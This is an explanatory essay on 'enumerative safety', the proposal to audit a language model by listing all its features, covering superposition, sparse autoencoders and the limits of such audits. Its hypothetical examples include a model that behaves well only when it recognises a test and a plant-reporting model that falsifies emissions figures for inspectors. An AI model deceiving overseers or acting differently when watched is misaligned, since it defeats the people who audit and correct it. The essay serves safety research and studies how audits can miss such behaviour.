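# Enumerative safety: the argument that a complete list of a model's features would let auditors rule out dangerous behaviour

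## Features, superposition and why auditors want a complete list

Enumerative safety is a proposal for checking whether a neural network is safe by listing every unit of meaning it uses internally and concluding from what is missing that certain dangerous behaviours cannot occur. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic put the idea forward in 2022. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers from the numbers inside it. An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a model on behalf of its developer, a regulator or the public, may want to certify that a model never deceives its users, but testing it from the outside cannot establish this.

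### The limit of testing

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that an auditor sees no failures on n inputs drawn at random from some pool is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n or higher, that chance is at most about 5%, so an auditor who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For a million tests, that bound is about three in a million.

For most engineering purposes that is a good result, but it doesn't show that the model never fails. A model that handles a billion requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day without contradicting the auditor's record. Tightening the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests, and no number of tests brings the bound to zero.

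The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the pool, which is probably the more serious limit. A model might behave well unless its prompt contains one particular string of twelve letters. There are about 95 million billion such strings, so a million random guesses would cover roughly one in 95 billion of them. Auditors who saw no bad behaviour in those tests would learn almost nothing about what the model does when someone types the right string. They would have the same problem with a model that behaves well only when it can recognise a test.

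If the model were an ordinary computer program, the auditor could also read the source code and look for the branch that checks for the string. A neural network has no such code, only a very large collection of numerical weights adjusted by training, so she would need a complete list of what those weights compute instead.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which the network's layers then update one after another. The list that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input is an *activation*. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the running list for each token as a "residual stream", which every block of the network reads from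 and adds its result to. Some blocks also compute an intermediate list and pass each number in it through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Each resulting number is a *neuron*.

The obvious plan would be to record what each neuron responds to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried something close to this on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and parts of it worked well. They found a car-detecting neuron whose connections to the previous layer make it respond to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. Windows, wheels and car are *features*, units of meaning that are present in an activation in varying strength. They form a *circuit*, a set of features joined by weighted connections through which they produce one another and, eventually, the output.

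Other neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. One in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the researchers could find no subtle property that these share. The problem is worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to ask for web pages). Such neurons are called "polysemantic", and they also make circuits harder to analyse. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, one connection has to carry 25 possible relations, as Olah and colleagues point out.

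Researchers therefore began treating features as directions rather than as single neurons. An activation of 512 numbers is an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. Researchers usually assume that each feature has a fixed direction in that space and that the length of its arrow is the feature's strength. The activation is then the sum of the arrows for all the features present. A feature corresponds to a single neuron only when its direction lies along one axis.

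The definition of a feature is less settled than this geometry suggests, which complicates any proposal to list all of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people can understand, which would leave out anything a network has discovered that people have not. The third, which they tentatively adopt, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular.

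### Five features in two dimensions

Olah and colleagues found a network that mixes its features. One layer has a clean car detector, but the next spreads "car" over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Their explanation was that this saves neurons, since a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same place. Storing more features than a network has dimensions is called *superposition*, and it makes the features interfere with one another.

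For example, an activation of only two numbers, a point on a plane, can hold five features in superposition. Each feature has an arrow of length 1, and neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so their tips form a regular pentagon. Projecting the activation onto a feature's arrow gives the read-out for that feature. When feature 1 alone is active, at strength 1, the five read-outs are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Features 2 and 5 seem slightly active although they are not, which is interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every read-out and then setting the negatives to zero removes the interference and leaves only feature 1, at a reduced strength of 0.69.

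Now let features 1 and 3 be active together, both at strength 1.

| Feature | Direction | Read-out, 1 active | After the rule | Read-out, 1 and 3 active | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

The rule reports feature 2, which is absent, and misses both features that are there. A cleverer rule would not help. The arrows for 1 and 3 add up to an arrow that points exactly along feature 2, with length 0.62, so the activation is the same one that feature 2 alone would produce at that strength. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state the general point: where two combinations of features yield the same activation, no decoder of any kind can separate them. (Neighbours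 fare better. Features 1 and 2 together come back correctly.)

Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active. If each of the five is active on half of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on 81% of inputs and the scheme is useless. If each is active on 1% of inputs, that figure falls to about 0.1%.

Elhage and colleagues found that training produces the same arrangement by itself. They trained tiny networks to squeeze five features into two numbers and rebuild them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The network also learned to subtract a small amount before the ReLU, much as in the rule above.

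Shi and colleagues quantify this tradeoff in an even smaller case, with two features in one dimension, each present with probability p. Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of p. Storing both in opposite directions fails only when both are present, which gives an expected squared error of 2p². When p is 0.01, superposition's expected error is one-fiftieth as large. Real layers have far more room than these examples, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

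Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much of this carries over to full-sized networks. A neuron that responds to several features also doesn't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, each on its own neuron. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the features still don't overlap and no information is lost.

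### How a sparse autoencoder builds a catalogue

Somebody drew the directions in the pentagon, but nobody knows the directions in a trained network, or how many there are. The standard tool for estimating them is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues developed it for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), at about the same time as Bricken and colleagues. The formulas below follow the slightly later version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024).

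Researchers first run the language model over a large body of text and record its activation x at one chosen layer for each token. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from a layer of just 512 neurons.

Next comes the encoder. The autoencoder has a dictionary with many more entries than x has numbers, to make room for features in superposition. For each entry i the encoder computes a strength:

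fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, one for each entry of x, and bᵢ is a number that acts as a threshold. The pentagon rule has this form, with the feature's arrow as eᵢ and −0.31 as bᵢ.

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The constant c is the same for every input. Researchers take the directions dᵢ to be the model's features. The difference between x and x̂ is the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture.

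Training adjusts all these numbers, a little at a time over very many activations, so as to lower a loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all active entries and is weighted by λ. Multiplying each strength by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, stops the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ, which would not make it any sparser.

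In the pentagon, the activation for feature 1 alone equals one unit of direction 1, but it also equals 1.62 units of direction 2 plus 1.62 units of direction 5. Both descriptions rebuild the activation perfectly, so they have the same reconstruction error. The penalty is λ for the correct description and 3.24λ for the other, so the correct one has the lower loss. When features 1 and 3 are active together, however, the penalty favours a false description. The true description has a penalty of 2λ, while feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 gives the same activation with a penalty of 0.62λ.

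The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active entries, but no term in it checks whether those entries match what the language model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, treats recovery of the underlying structure as a separate question that needs its own evidence. The penalty on activation strength also weakens the right entries along with the wrong ones. Newer designs try to avoid this. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of entries per input, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for activation.

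### How the entries get their labels

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered, unlabelled directions. To label an entry, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they share. Templeton and colleagues found many passages about the Golden Gate Bridge for entry 31,164,353 of their largest dictionary, and labelled it accordingly. They then had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate samples of activating text against the label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text).

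Cunningham and colleagues used a stricter procedure that OpenAI researchers had introduced for neurons. A language model reads samples of text on which an entry is active and writes a description. A model then predicts, from the description alone, how active the entry will be on other samples. The entry's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Scores varied widely among the first five entries in one dictionary, which were not chosen for quality. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and a description about the number 5 scored 0.57. Descriptions about parts of names and legal terms scored 0.33 and 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description.

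Researchers can also label an entry by its effects. Cunningham and colleagues found an entry that is active on apostrophes. Removing it from the activation lowered the model's prediction of a following "s" more than its prediction of any other token, as expected for words like "let's". But this entry is not active on every apostrophe, and other entries cover the ones in "don't" or "we'll". An auditor who read the label "apostrophe" and saw the entry inactive would be wrong to conclude that the text contained no apostrophes.

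Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis about when an entry is active. They grade a label as weakly supported if it rests only on hand-picked activating examples. Correct predictions on unseen text provide stronger support, including predictions that the entry will stay inactive on near misses.

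## The argument for enumerative safety as its authors set it out

A good label tells an auditor what one dictionary entry responds to. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know what the auditor could conclude if she had every entry. They set out the idea near the end of *Toy Models of Superposition*, under the heading "The Strategic Picture of Superposition", and give it as a large part of their reason for studying superposition. They offer no proof or experiment for it, and write more about the difficulties than about the argument.

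### A claim about every feature

Elhage and colleagues would like to be confident that a model will never "deliberately deceive" or manipulate people, but say it is unclear how anyone could show this. They propose identifying every feature and going through the whole list, which would give researchers a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of the network's computation. In logic, the universal quantifier is the phrase "for all", and a *universal claim* is a statement about every member of a set, such as every feature, circuit or input.

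Nobody can check every possible input to a model. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. A list of the model's features would be far shorter. If it had 30 million entries, an auditor who read one per second without stopping would finish in just under a year. The proposal is attractive because auditors might be able to establish a claim about all inputs by checking the list.

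A complete list might also help with "unknown unknowns", meaning safety problems that nobody has thought to look for. To test whether a model conceals its mistakes from users, someone must first suspect that it might. An auditor who reads every entry would come across a feature for concealing mistakes even if nobody had suspected it. Elhage and colleagues write that this would cover the network's behaviour "in a sense", but they don't explain what they mean by that.

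They qualify the claim in a footnote. A full list would make it easy to establish that a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature, but they write that this "isn't quite what we want", because they expect any model that has to represent the world to represent unsavoury behaviour too. A model that can summarise a spy novel or warn a bank's customer about a scam must represent deception somehow. An auditor will therefore almost certainly find features for deception on the list, and will learn little from their presence about whether the model deceives anyone.

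Their fallback is a claim about circuits, for instance that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in circuits "X, Y and Z". They think it "may be possible" to make such claims, but they don't name an actual circuit. Even in the main text they call the quantifier only "a significant step towards" showing that certain types of circuit don't exist. The founding text therefore makes a narrower and more plausible claim than the phrase "a complete list of features" suggests.

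### Listing features and undoing superposition

Elhage and colleagues argue that listing all the features and undoing superposition are the same problem. If a network has no superposition and each of its features lines up with a neuron, as many do in the early layers of InceptionV1, an auditor could list the features by listing the neurons. If the network has superposition but the auditor already knows every feature's direction, she could use compressed sensing, a family of methods for recovering a long list of numbers from a short one when most of the long list is zeros. These methods would "unfold" each activation into that of a larger network with one neuron per feature.

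In the pentagon example, unfolding turns two numbers into five. An activation of length 1 along the first arrow correctly becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Elhage and colleagues add that the method works "with high probability", and it sometimes fails in the pentagon. For instance, features 1 and 3 together unfold to (0, 0.62, 0, 0, 0), as if only feature 2 were active. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about one input in 2,000 unfolds wrongly. That error rate is acceptable to a researcher studying what a network usually does, but it is more of a problem for a claim about every input, because somebody who chooses the inputs can choose the ones that fail.

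Superposition also undermines simpler methods that don't need a full list. An auditor who only wants an alarm for deception could take the average direction of the activations from known examples and measure how closely each new activation points the same way. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If feature 2 in the pentagon stood for deception, an activation containing only feature 1 would score 0.31 against it, although no deception is present.

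Elhage and colleagues point out that she also can't find the features one at a time, by subtracting everything along one feature's direction and looking for the next feature in what remains. When she removes the first arrow's direction from the pentagon, the plane collapses to a line on which features 2 and 3 point the same way, so she can no longer tell them apart. Under superposition, one direction is hard to interpret reliably without knowing the others.

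### Three routes to a complete list

Elhage and colleagues consider three ways to obtain the list: training models without superposition, finding the features of an ordinary model after training, or combining the two by changing the model to make its features easier to find. They believe all three are possible if the model's performance doesn't matter, but write that for large language models all of them "begin to look very difficult".

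Tiny networks are easy to train without superposition. Researchers add a penalty on the hidden activations, and the network stops representing its less important features. In the toy experiments superposition disappeared past a fairly sharp threshold, which Elhage and colleagues took as a sign that it might be possible to eliminate it and not only reduce it. The drawback is that the network performs worse. Language models seem to use very many features that are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues give themselves as an example, since language models have information about several of them, though their names presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. With so many rare features to store, a network with superposition probably performs like a much larger network without it.

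Elhage and colleagues suggest one reason why avoiding superposition might be less of a disadvantage than it looks. Developers are limited by how much arithmetic they can run, and the number of neurons matters only because each neuron usually adds arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks for each token, so it can have many more neurons for about the same arithmetic. In the extreme case, a model would do arithmetic only for active neurons. Replacing one neuron that serves five features with five separate neurons would then require no extra arithmetic and would remove the interference. They call this bound probably too optimistic and use it only to argue that competitive models without superposition remain plausible.

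Finding the features afterwards leaves the model's performance alone, and sparse autoencoders belong to this approach. Elhage and colleagues foresaw several problems with it before anyone had tried it on a large language model:

- In a network without superposition, the number of features is the number of neurons. When researchers search for directions afterwards, they don't know how many they should find.
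- The features they find are "virtual neurons", which are a step removed from the neurons that the network actually has.
- For a truly large model, the search would start from a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and the set of features might have to be a thousand or more times larger than the set of neurons.
- Interference pushes a network that is learning to avoid superposition in the right direction. Researchers who come along afterwards have to deal with whatever superposition training has left.

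The argument for the combined approach is that training should settle on the amount of superposition that gives the lowest loss. Because the loss curve is flat at its lowest point, developers should be able to reduce superposition a little with almost no increase in loss. How much this would help the later search for features is an open question.

Elhage and colleagues also doubt that analysing a model on a narrow subject, such as legal text, would support safety claims, which have to hold for all inputs, including inputs unlike the training data. On a narrow subject, a researcher might be able to analyse the model as if it had no superposition, because toy networks tend to put features that occur together at nearly right angles.

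### Where the idea and its name came from

The idea predates the term "enumerative safety". In 2019 Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, led an interpretability group at OpenAI. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, but warned that the post is his own interpretation. In his account, Olah thought that developers could inspect a model before releasing it, and discard it and try again if it had learned something dangerous, and that interpretability methods should not have to "get lucky" to find a problem.

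Olah compared the work to decompiling a program, or turning machine instructions back into code that people can read. The code for a neural network might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but he expected it to be faithful to the network and readable by anyone willing to inspect every neuron. The 2019 account thus already includes the idea of going through all the parts, though the plan was supposed to work only as long as the model was not actively trying to deceive the tools.

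Hubinger developed the logical side of the argument in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), published before *Toy Models of Superposition*. He distinguished best-case transparency, where a researcher picks one part of a model and works out what it does, from worst-case transparency, where the researcher asks "does X exist in the model anywhere?" He saw alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, as mostly a worst-case problem, because people need to know that no part of a model is dangerous. He thought researchers might achieve worst-case transparency by understanding more and more pieces of a model until they understood all of them and could check for X directly, although he didn't expect this to be the easiest path.

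Hubinger was mainly worried about models that behave well in training because they recognise that they are being trained. Such a model might misbehave only in situations that developers find very hard to simulate, so he wanted to look for the mechanism rather than the behaviour. He also saw that these models would be the hardest to inspect. The deception could be in parts that researchers did not yet understand, or in interactions between parts that they did, and the model could simply avoid thinking about deception very often.

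Elhage and colleagues use the name "enumerative safety", already in quotation marks, in their list of author contributions but not in the passage that sets out the argument. They credit Nelson Elhage with recognising the idea's potential importance and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with articulating it further. This may well be the name's first appearance in print.

A year later Cunningham and colleagues defined enumerative safety, crediting the idea to Elhage and colleagues. They call it an "ambitious dream" in which researchers would use a complete list of a model's features to explain its computations in terms people can understand, and would thereby guarantee that the model will not behave dangerously, for example by deceiving people. This guarantee is a much stronger claim than the one in the 2022 text, and the definition leaves out the footnote about circuits.

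Cunningham and colleagues did not claim to be close to enumerative safety. In one test, they replaced the second-layer activations of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with their dictionary's reconstruction of them. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40, which showed that the dictionary was missing information the model used.

### What Olah claimed in 2023

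Olah, by then at Anthropic, presented the idea to other researchers in a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023), which contains the clearest statement of how the steps connect. He would like to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do some harmful thing X in any situation it could be in. His best guess was that researchers could do this by showing that the model has no features that take part in deliberately doing X. He added that this would be a claim about the circuits those features belong to. He called this a "very ambitious and wild and kind of crazy thing to be aiming for" and said that nobody was close to being able to do it.

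He named two obstacles, superposition and scale. He was fairly optimistic about scale, because researchers might automate the work with AI or find patterns that repeat throughout a network. Superposition worried him much more, and he asked, "How can we know that we've got everything?" A feature might lie along a direction that nobody has examined and be active very rarely, and when it is active the model might behave quite differently.

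In May, Olah (2023) returned to the subject in *Interpretability Dreams*. The aim is to show that "a model will never lie" or will never manipulate people. He notes that machine learning normally deals with average performance, whereas safety depends on the worst case. He thinks the task is slightly easier because researchers are perhaps concerned only with deliberate failures, though he finds it very unclear how they could capture what "deliberate" means. If researchers could solve both superposition and scale, a complete set of features might give them "a hook to enumerate over". He calls this a "vague, highly speculative idea" that has a significant chance of not working.

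Olah argues that work on small parts of a model could support claims about the whole. Researchers can reason mathematically about how a small enough circuit behaves, and with enough effort they might break statements about the whole model into statements about circuits. Working from the top down is riskier. A researcher looking for a dog-head detector in a vision model can seem to find one in a layer that has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because those together predict a dog's head very well.

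### The five premises

None of these authors sets the argument out step by step. Put together from their texts, it has five premises:

1. The model's computation splits into features and the connections between them.
2. Researchers can find all of them.
3. Researchers can describe each one correctly.
4. If the model had dangerous cognition, meaning internal processing that would lead it to do things like deceive its users, an auditor would recognise it in the descriptions.
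5. Whatever the list leaves out cannot change the model's behaviour in ways that matter.

The conclusion is that if an auditor goes through the list and finds nothing dangerous, the model will not behave dangerously. The last premise would be unnecessary if the list were truly complete, but every feature catalogue so far has some reconstruction error, and an auditor needs a reason to ignore it.

The authors differ in how much support they give each premise. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that a network's computation splits into features, and they expect it to hold widely. They want features whose meaning doesn't depend on which other features are active, and they compare these to the variables in a computer program's memory. Without such a split, they think, there is little hope of understanding a network, because even if each of the 512 numbers in a small activation could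 only be high or low, there would be about 10¹⁵⁴ possible activations. The definition of a feature is still the weak point. In his talk, Olah said that in his heart he believes a feature is a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but that he doesn't know how to define this properly.

Finding all of the features is the premise that worried Olah most, and rare features are the main reason. He guessed that language models have a representation of him although his name might come up only once in 100 million or a billion tokens. At one in a billion, a data set of 8 billion activations would contain the feature about eight times, which doesn't give an autoencoder much to learn from. (A feature that a model uses only when it sees a secret password might not be in the data at all.)

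A deeper problem may be that a model has no single complete list of features. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, their dictionaries lost accuracy smoothly as they became sparser, and no setting stood out as the right balance. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break up the activations, though they thought confirming it would take many more experiments. If they are right, a researcher could finish one list without knowing whether a different, equally good list would have contained something alarming.

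The founding texts treat describing features correctly as mostly a matter of labour. Olah treats a label, or a picture of what a neuron responds to, as something like a variable name, and he thinks the real definition is in the weights. A researcher who doubts the window and wheel detectors behind the car detector in InceptionV1 can trace them back all the way to the input. But people may not have the concept that a feature stands for. Elhage and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might discover a chemical structure that people don't initially understand. In the 2019 post, Olah expected models' concepts to become clearer as the models improved to roughly human level, and more alien after that.

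Researchers could have AI systems write the descriptions, and Olah thought in 2023 that this might be necessary. He objected that people would then be relying on one AI system to audit another. There may be ways around this problem, but he suspected that many of them would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods, which would remove much of the reason for having it.

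The founding texts are least helpful on whether an auditor would recognise danger in a list of features. Hubinger says that people know some of the relevant properties when they see them. That would be reassuring if a dangerous model had an entry labelled "plan to deceive the user", but less so if the danger lay in how a dozen harmless entries work together, a possibility he raised himself. Olah's restriction to deliberate failures doesn't help much, since an auditor would still need to know what deliberation looks like in a list of features.

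The proponents imagined a complete list, so they had little reason to argue that anything left out of it would be harmless. The perplexity result shows only that what was left out in one small model affected how well the model predicted text in general. The omitted part could be irrelevant to safety, or it could be where the rare and dangerous behaviour is.

### Three conclusions of different strength

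"The model will not behave dangerously" can mean at least three things. A bank that uses a language model to answer its customers' questions might want to know that it will never defraud them, and an auditor could try to show any of the following:

- No dangerous feature exists. The model has no feature for fraud.
- No dangerous circuit exists. The model may have features for fraud, but they do not feed into the circuits that produce its own requests for money.
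- No input produces the behaviour. Whatever anyone types, the model will not defraud a customer.

The claim about features would be the easiest to check, because the auditor only needs to read the list once. It is also the least useful, because it is false for any model good enough to warn a bank's customers about fraud, as Elhage and colleagues point out in a footnote.

They actually hope to support the claim about circuits, which requires much more than a list of features because the auditor also needs the connections between them. If two layers have 30 million features each, there are 900 trillion possible connections between them, and a circuit may run through many layers. Most of those connections may be negligible, and Olah hopes that features fall into families that people can understand together, as they can understand a large database without reading every record. The auditor would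 still have to decide which circuits are dangerous. In the bank's model, a feature for fraud has to feed into the circuit that writes warnings, and that circuit may well share parts with the one that writes payment requests.

The bank actually wants the claim about inputs. Olah starts from this claim in his talk, when he speaks of all the situations a model could be in, and Cunningham and colleagues mean the same thing by a guarantee. To get from a claim about circuits to one about inputs, the auditor has to assume that the circuits she has described account for everything the model does on every input, including inputs designed to cause trouble.

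Elhage and colleagues separately report a result in the same paper that bears on this assumption. Interference between features normally matters little, but an attacker can make its effects add up by changing many inputs slightly, each in the most harmful direction. Elhage and colleagues measured this with attacks at most a tenth the size of the average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers were hesitant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from interference. But if some of it does, an auditor could correctly identify every feature and every intended connection between features, and still miss what the network does when an attacker exploits the interference.

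## What a complete list of features would and would not prove

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind write that enumerative safety requires people to interpret the features accurately and to be confident that the method has missed nothing. They call the proposal extremely ambitious and probably unachievable with current techniques. Even if an auditor met both conditions, she would need to do more before she could say that the model is safe.

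### What each conclusion needs

Let F be the set of a model's features, C the set of its circuits and U the set of possible inputs. The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ¬ means "not". P(f) means that feature f stands for something dangerous, Q(c) that circuit c produces dangerous behaviour, and B(u) that the model behaves badly on input u. The three conclusions from the bank example then look like this:

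| Conclusion | In symbols | What the auditor must add |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous feature exists | ∀f ∈ F: ¬P(f) | Labels that are correct on every input |
| No dangerous circuit exists | ∀c ∈ C: ¬Q(c) | A list of connections and a way to judge features in combination |
| No input produces the behaviour | ∀u ∈ U: ¬B(u) | A bound on the reconstruction error that holds for every input |

An auditor can't check a claim about a model's features without considering inputs, because a feature's label is correct only if the feature is active on exactly the inputs the label is true of. Verifying a label therefore means verifying a claim about every input, which she hoped to avoid. If researchers write labels after reading a sample of text, the labels have the same weakness as any other test on a sample. She could avoid this by working out from the weights what each feature responds to, but researchers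 have managed that only for small networks.

The claim about circuits also needs a different kind of evidence. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. A claim near the bottom is that a decoder can read a feature's strength from an activation. The top-level claim is that an account based on features correctly predicts how the model would behave in situations not used to build the account. The auditor needs evidence for the top-level claim, because a model can hold information it never uses.

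To reach the claim about inputs, she has to show that what her list leaves out could not have changed the outcome. Suppose s measures how much the model favours a harmful reply over the best harmless one, so that it gives the harmful reply only if s is above zero. Suppose also that s changes by at most L when the activation moves by a distance of 1. If x is the true activation and x̂ is the one rebuilt from the list, then

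s(x) ≤ s(x̂) + L‖x − x̂‖

If s(x̂) is −2 and L is 3, the model is safe as long as the reconstruction error is below 0.67. An average error of 0.1 over a billion tokens isn't enough, because a single input with an error of 1 could still produce the harmful reply. For a network with many layers, the smallest provable L is also likely to be much larger than 3. A complete list would leave no error, but the auditor can measure the error only on inputs she tries.

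### Deception without a deception feature

Suppose a chemical plant uses a language model to report its dust emissions, and the legal limit is 50 milligrams per cubic metre. The model has three features that matter here. Feature a means "the reader is an inspector", feature b means "the true figure is bad", and feature g means "state the good figure", which makes the model write 45 whatever the gauge shows. The connections between them are very simple:

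g = ReLU(a + b − 1)

| Reader | Gauge | a | b | g | Figure the model states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Engineer | 80 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Inspector | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Inspector | 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 45 |

Each feature also has an honest use. The model writes more formally when a is active, and warns the plant's engineers when b is active. It uses g when a trainee asks what a passing report looks like. An auditor reading the list finds three harmless features and none for deception, yet the model lies to inspectors whenever there is something to hide.

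A list of connections would let her find this, but only if she considered both connections and the −1 together, worked out all four cases, and recognised that the last one is a lie. Neither the connection from a to g nor the one from b has any effect by itself, because the −1 cancels it.

A defender of enumerative safety could reply that "state the good figure" is a bad label. The feature is active both when a trainee asks for a sample and when an inspector is about to see a bad reading, so a label that was correct on every input would mention both cases. I think this is right in principle, but such a label describes the circuit, so someone would have to analyse the circuit to write it. A label based on examples could easily miss the inspector case. If one in a thousand of the texts that activate g is a falsified report, 20 random examples will include none 98% of the time.

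Something similar may happen in real models. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), researchers had language models play a game in which the models lied, and looked at features from GemmaScope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Features automatically labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and the like stayed inactive in most of the examples of lying. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. An auditor therefore can't treat an inactive "deception" feature as evidence of honesty. The lies may have come from combinations of harmless features, but it is also possible that the labels were wrong or that the catalogue lacked the right feature.

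### A deception feature without deception

The opposite error is to judge a harmless model dangerous because one of its features looks dangerous. Suppose a model has a feature that is active on sentences such as "The colonel smiled and told the widow that her son was safe", in a story where the reader already knows that the son is dead. The label "one person deceives another" is correct, but the model needs the feature to follow the plot, and it feeds only into features that predict what the widow will do and how the colonel will feel.

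The two examples show that the absence of dangerous features is neither sufficient nor necessary for good behaviour, since the plant's model has none and lies, while the novel reader has at least one and is honest. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits in which these features take part, and that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

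In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues fall back on the claim that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. This works for the novel reader but not for the plant's model, which has no such feature. The auditor would do better with a claim that doesn't mention deception, such as "no feature that describes the reader takes part in the circuit that chooses the figure". Feature a makes this claim false, so she would find the behaviour without having to recognise it as a lie.

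This kind of claim has its own difficulty, because honest models also adjust figures to their readers. An inspector may want milligrams per cubic metre, while a manager wants a percentage of the limit. The auditor would need a rule that lets the reader affect the units but not the quantity, and a similar rule for each kind of behaviour she cares about. She would then have to think of the dangers in advance, and would lose some of the protection against unforeseen dangers that made a complete list attractive.

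### The number of combinations

If a combination of features can be dangerous, the auditor might try to check combinations too. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary has 34 million features, which make about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ pairs. A computer that checked a million pairs a second would need about 18 years. The inspector example involves three features, and 34 million features make about 6.5 × 10²¹ triples, which would take the same computer about 200 million years to check at the same rate.

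The auditor doesn't need to check every combination, because most features don't interact. If each feature has only 50 strong incoming connections, there are 1,225 pairs of inputs per feature and about 42 billion across all 34 million features. The computer would check these in under 12 hours. Sparse connections make the problem manageable, at least for circuits that are one step deep.

Checking only the strong connections could miss the combined effect of many weak ones. Suppose the auditor ignores every connection with a weight below 0.01, and 100 features are active at strength 1. The ignored connections could together add almost 1 to the total, about as much as the inspector feature contributes in the plant's model. She would need a bound on their combined effect, just as she needs one for the reconstruction error. The computer would also need a rule for what counts as a dangerous pair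 of features, since no person can judge 42 billion pairs.

### Reading the active features from an activation

An auditor who knows every feature's direction could use compressed sensing, as Elhage and colleagues proposed, to find which features are active on a given input. Suppose the model has N features and at most K of them are active at once. The activation is x = Az, where z lists the N feature strengths and A is a matrix with one column for each feature's direction. Because x has far fewer numbers than z, infinitely many lists of strengths give the same x. Basis pursuit picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values.

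*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) starts from a classical result that basis pursuit always finds the true list of active features if the feature directions are suitable. When at most K of N features are active, suitable directions exist once the activation has about K ln(N/K) dimensions, up to a constant factor. For 100 active features out of 34 million, K ln(N/K) is about 1,270. Language model activations typically have thousands of dimensions, so recovery is at least plausible if the constant is small.

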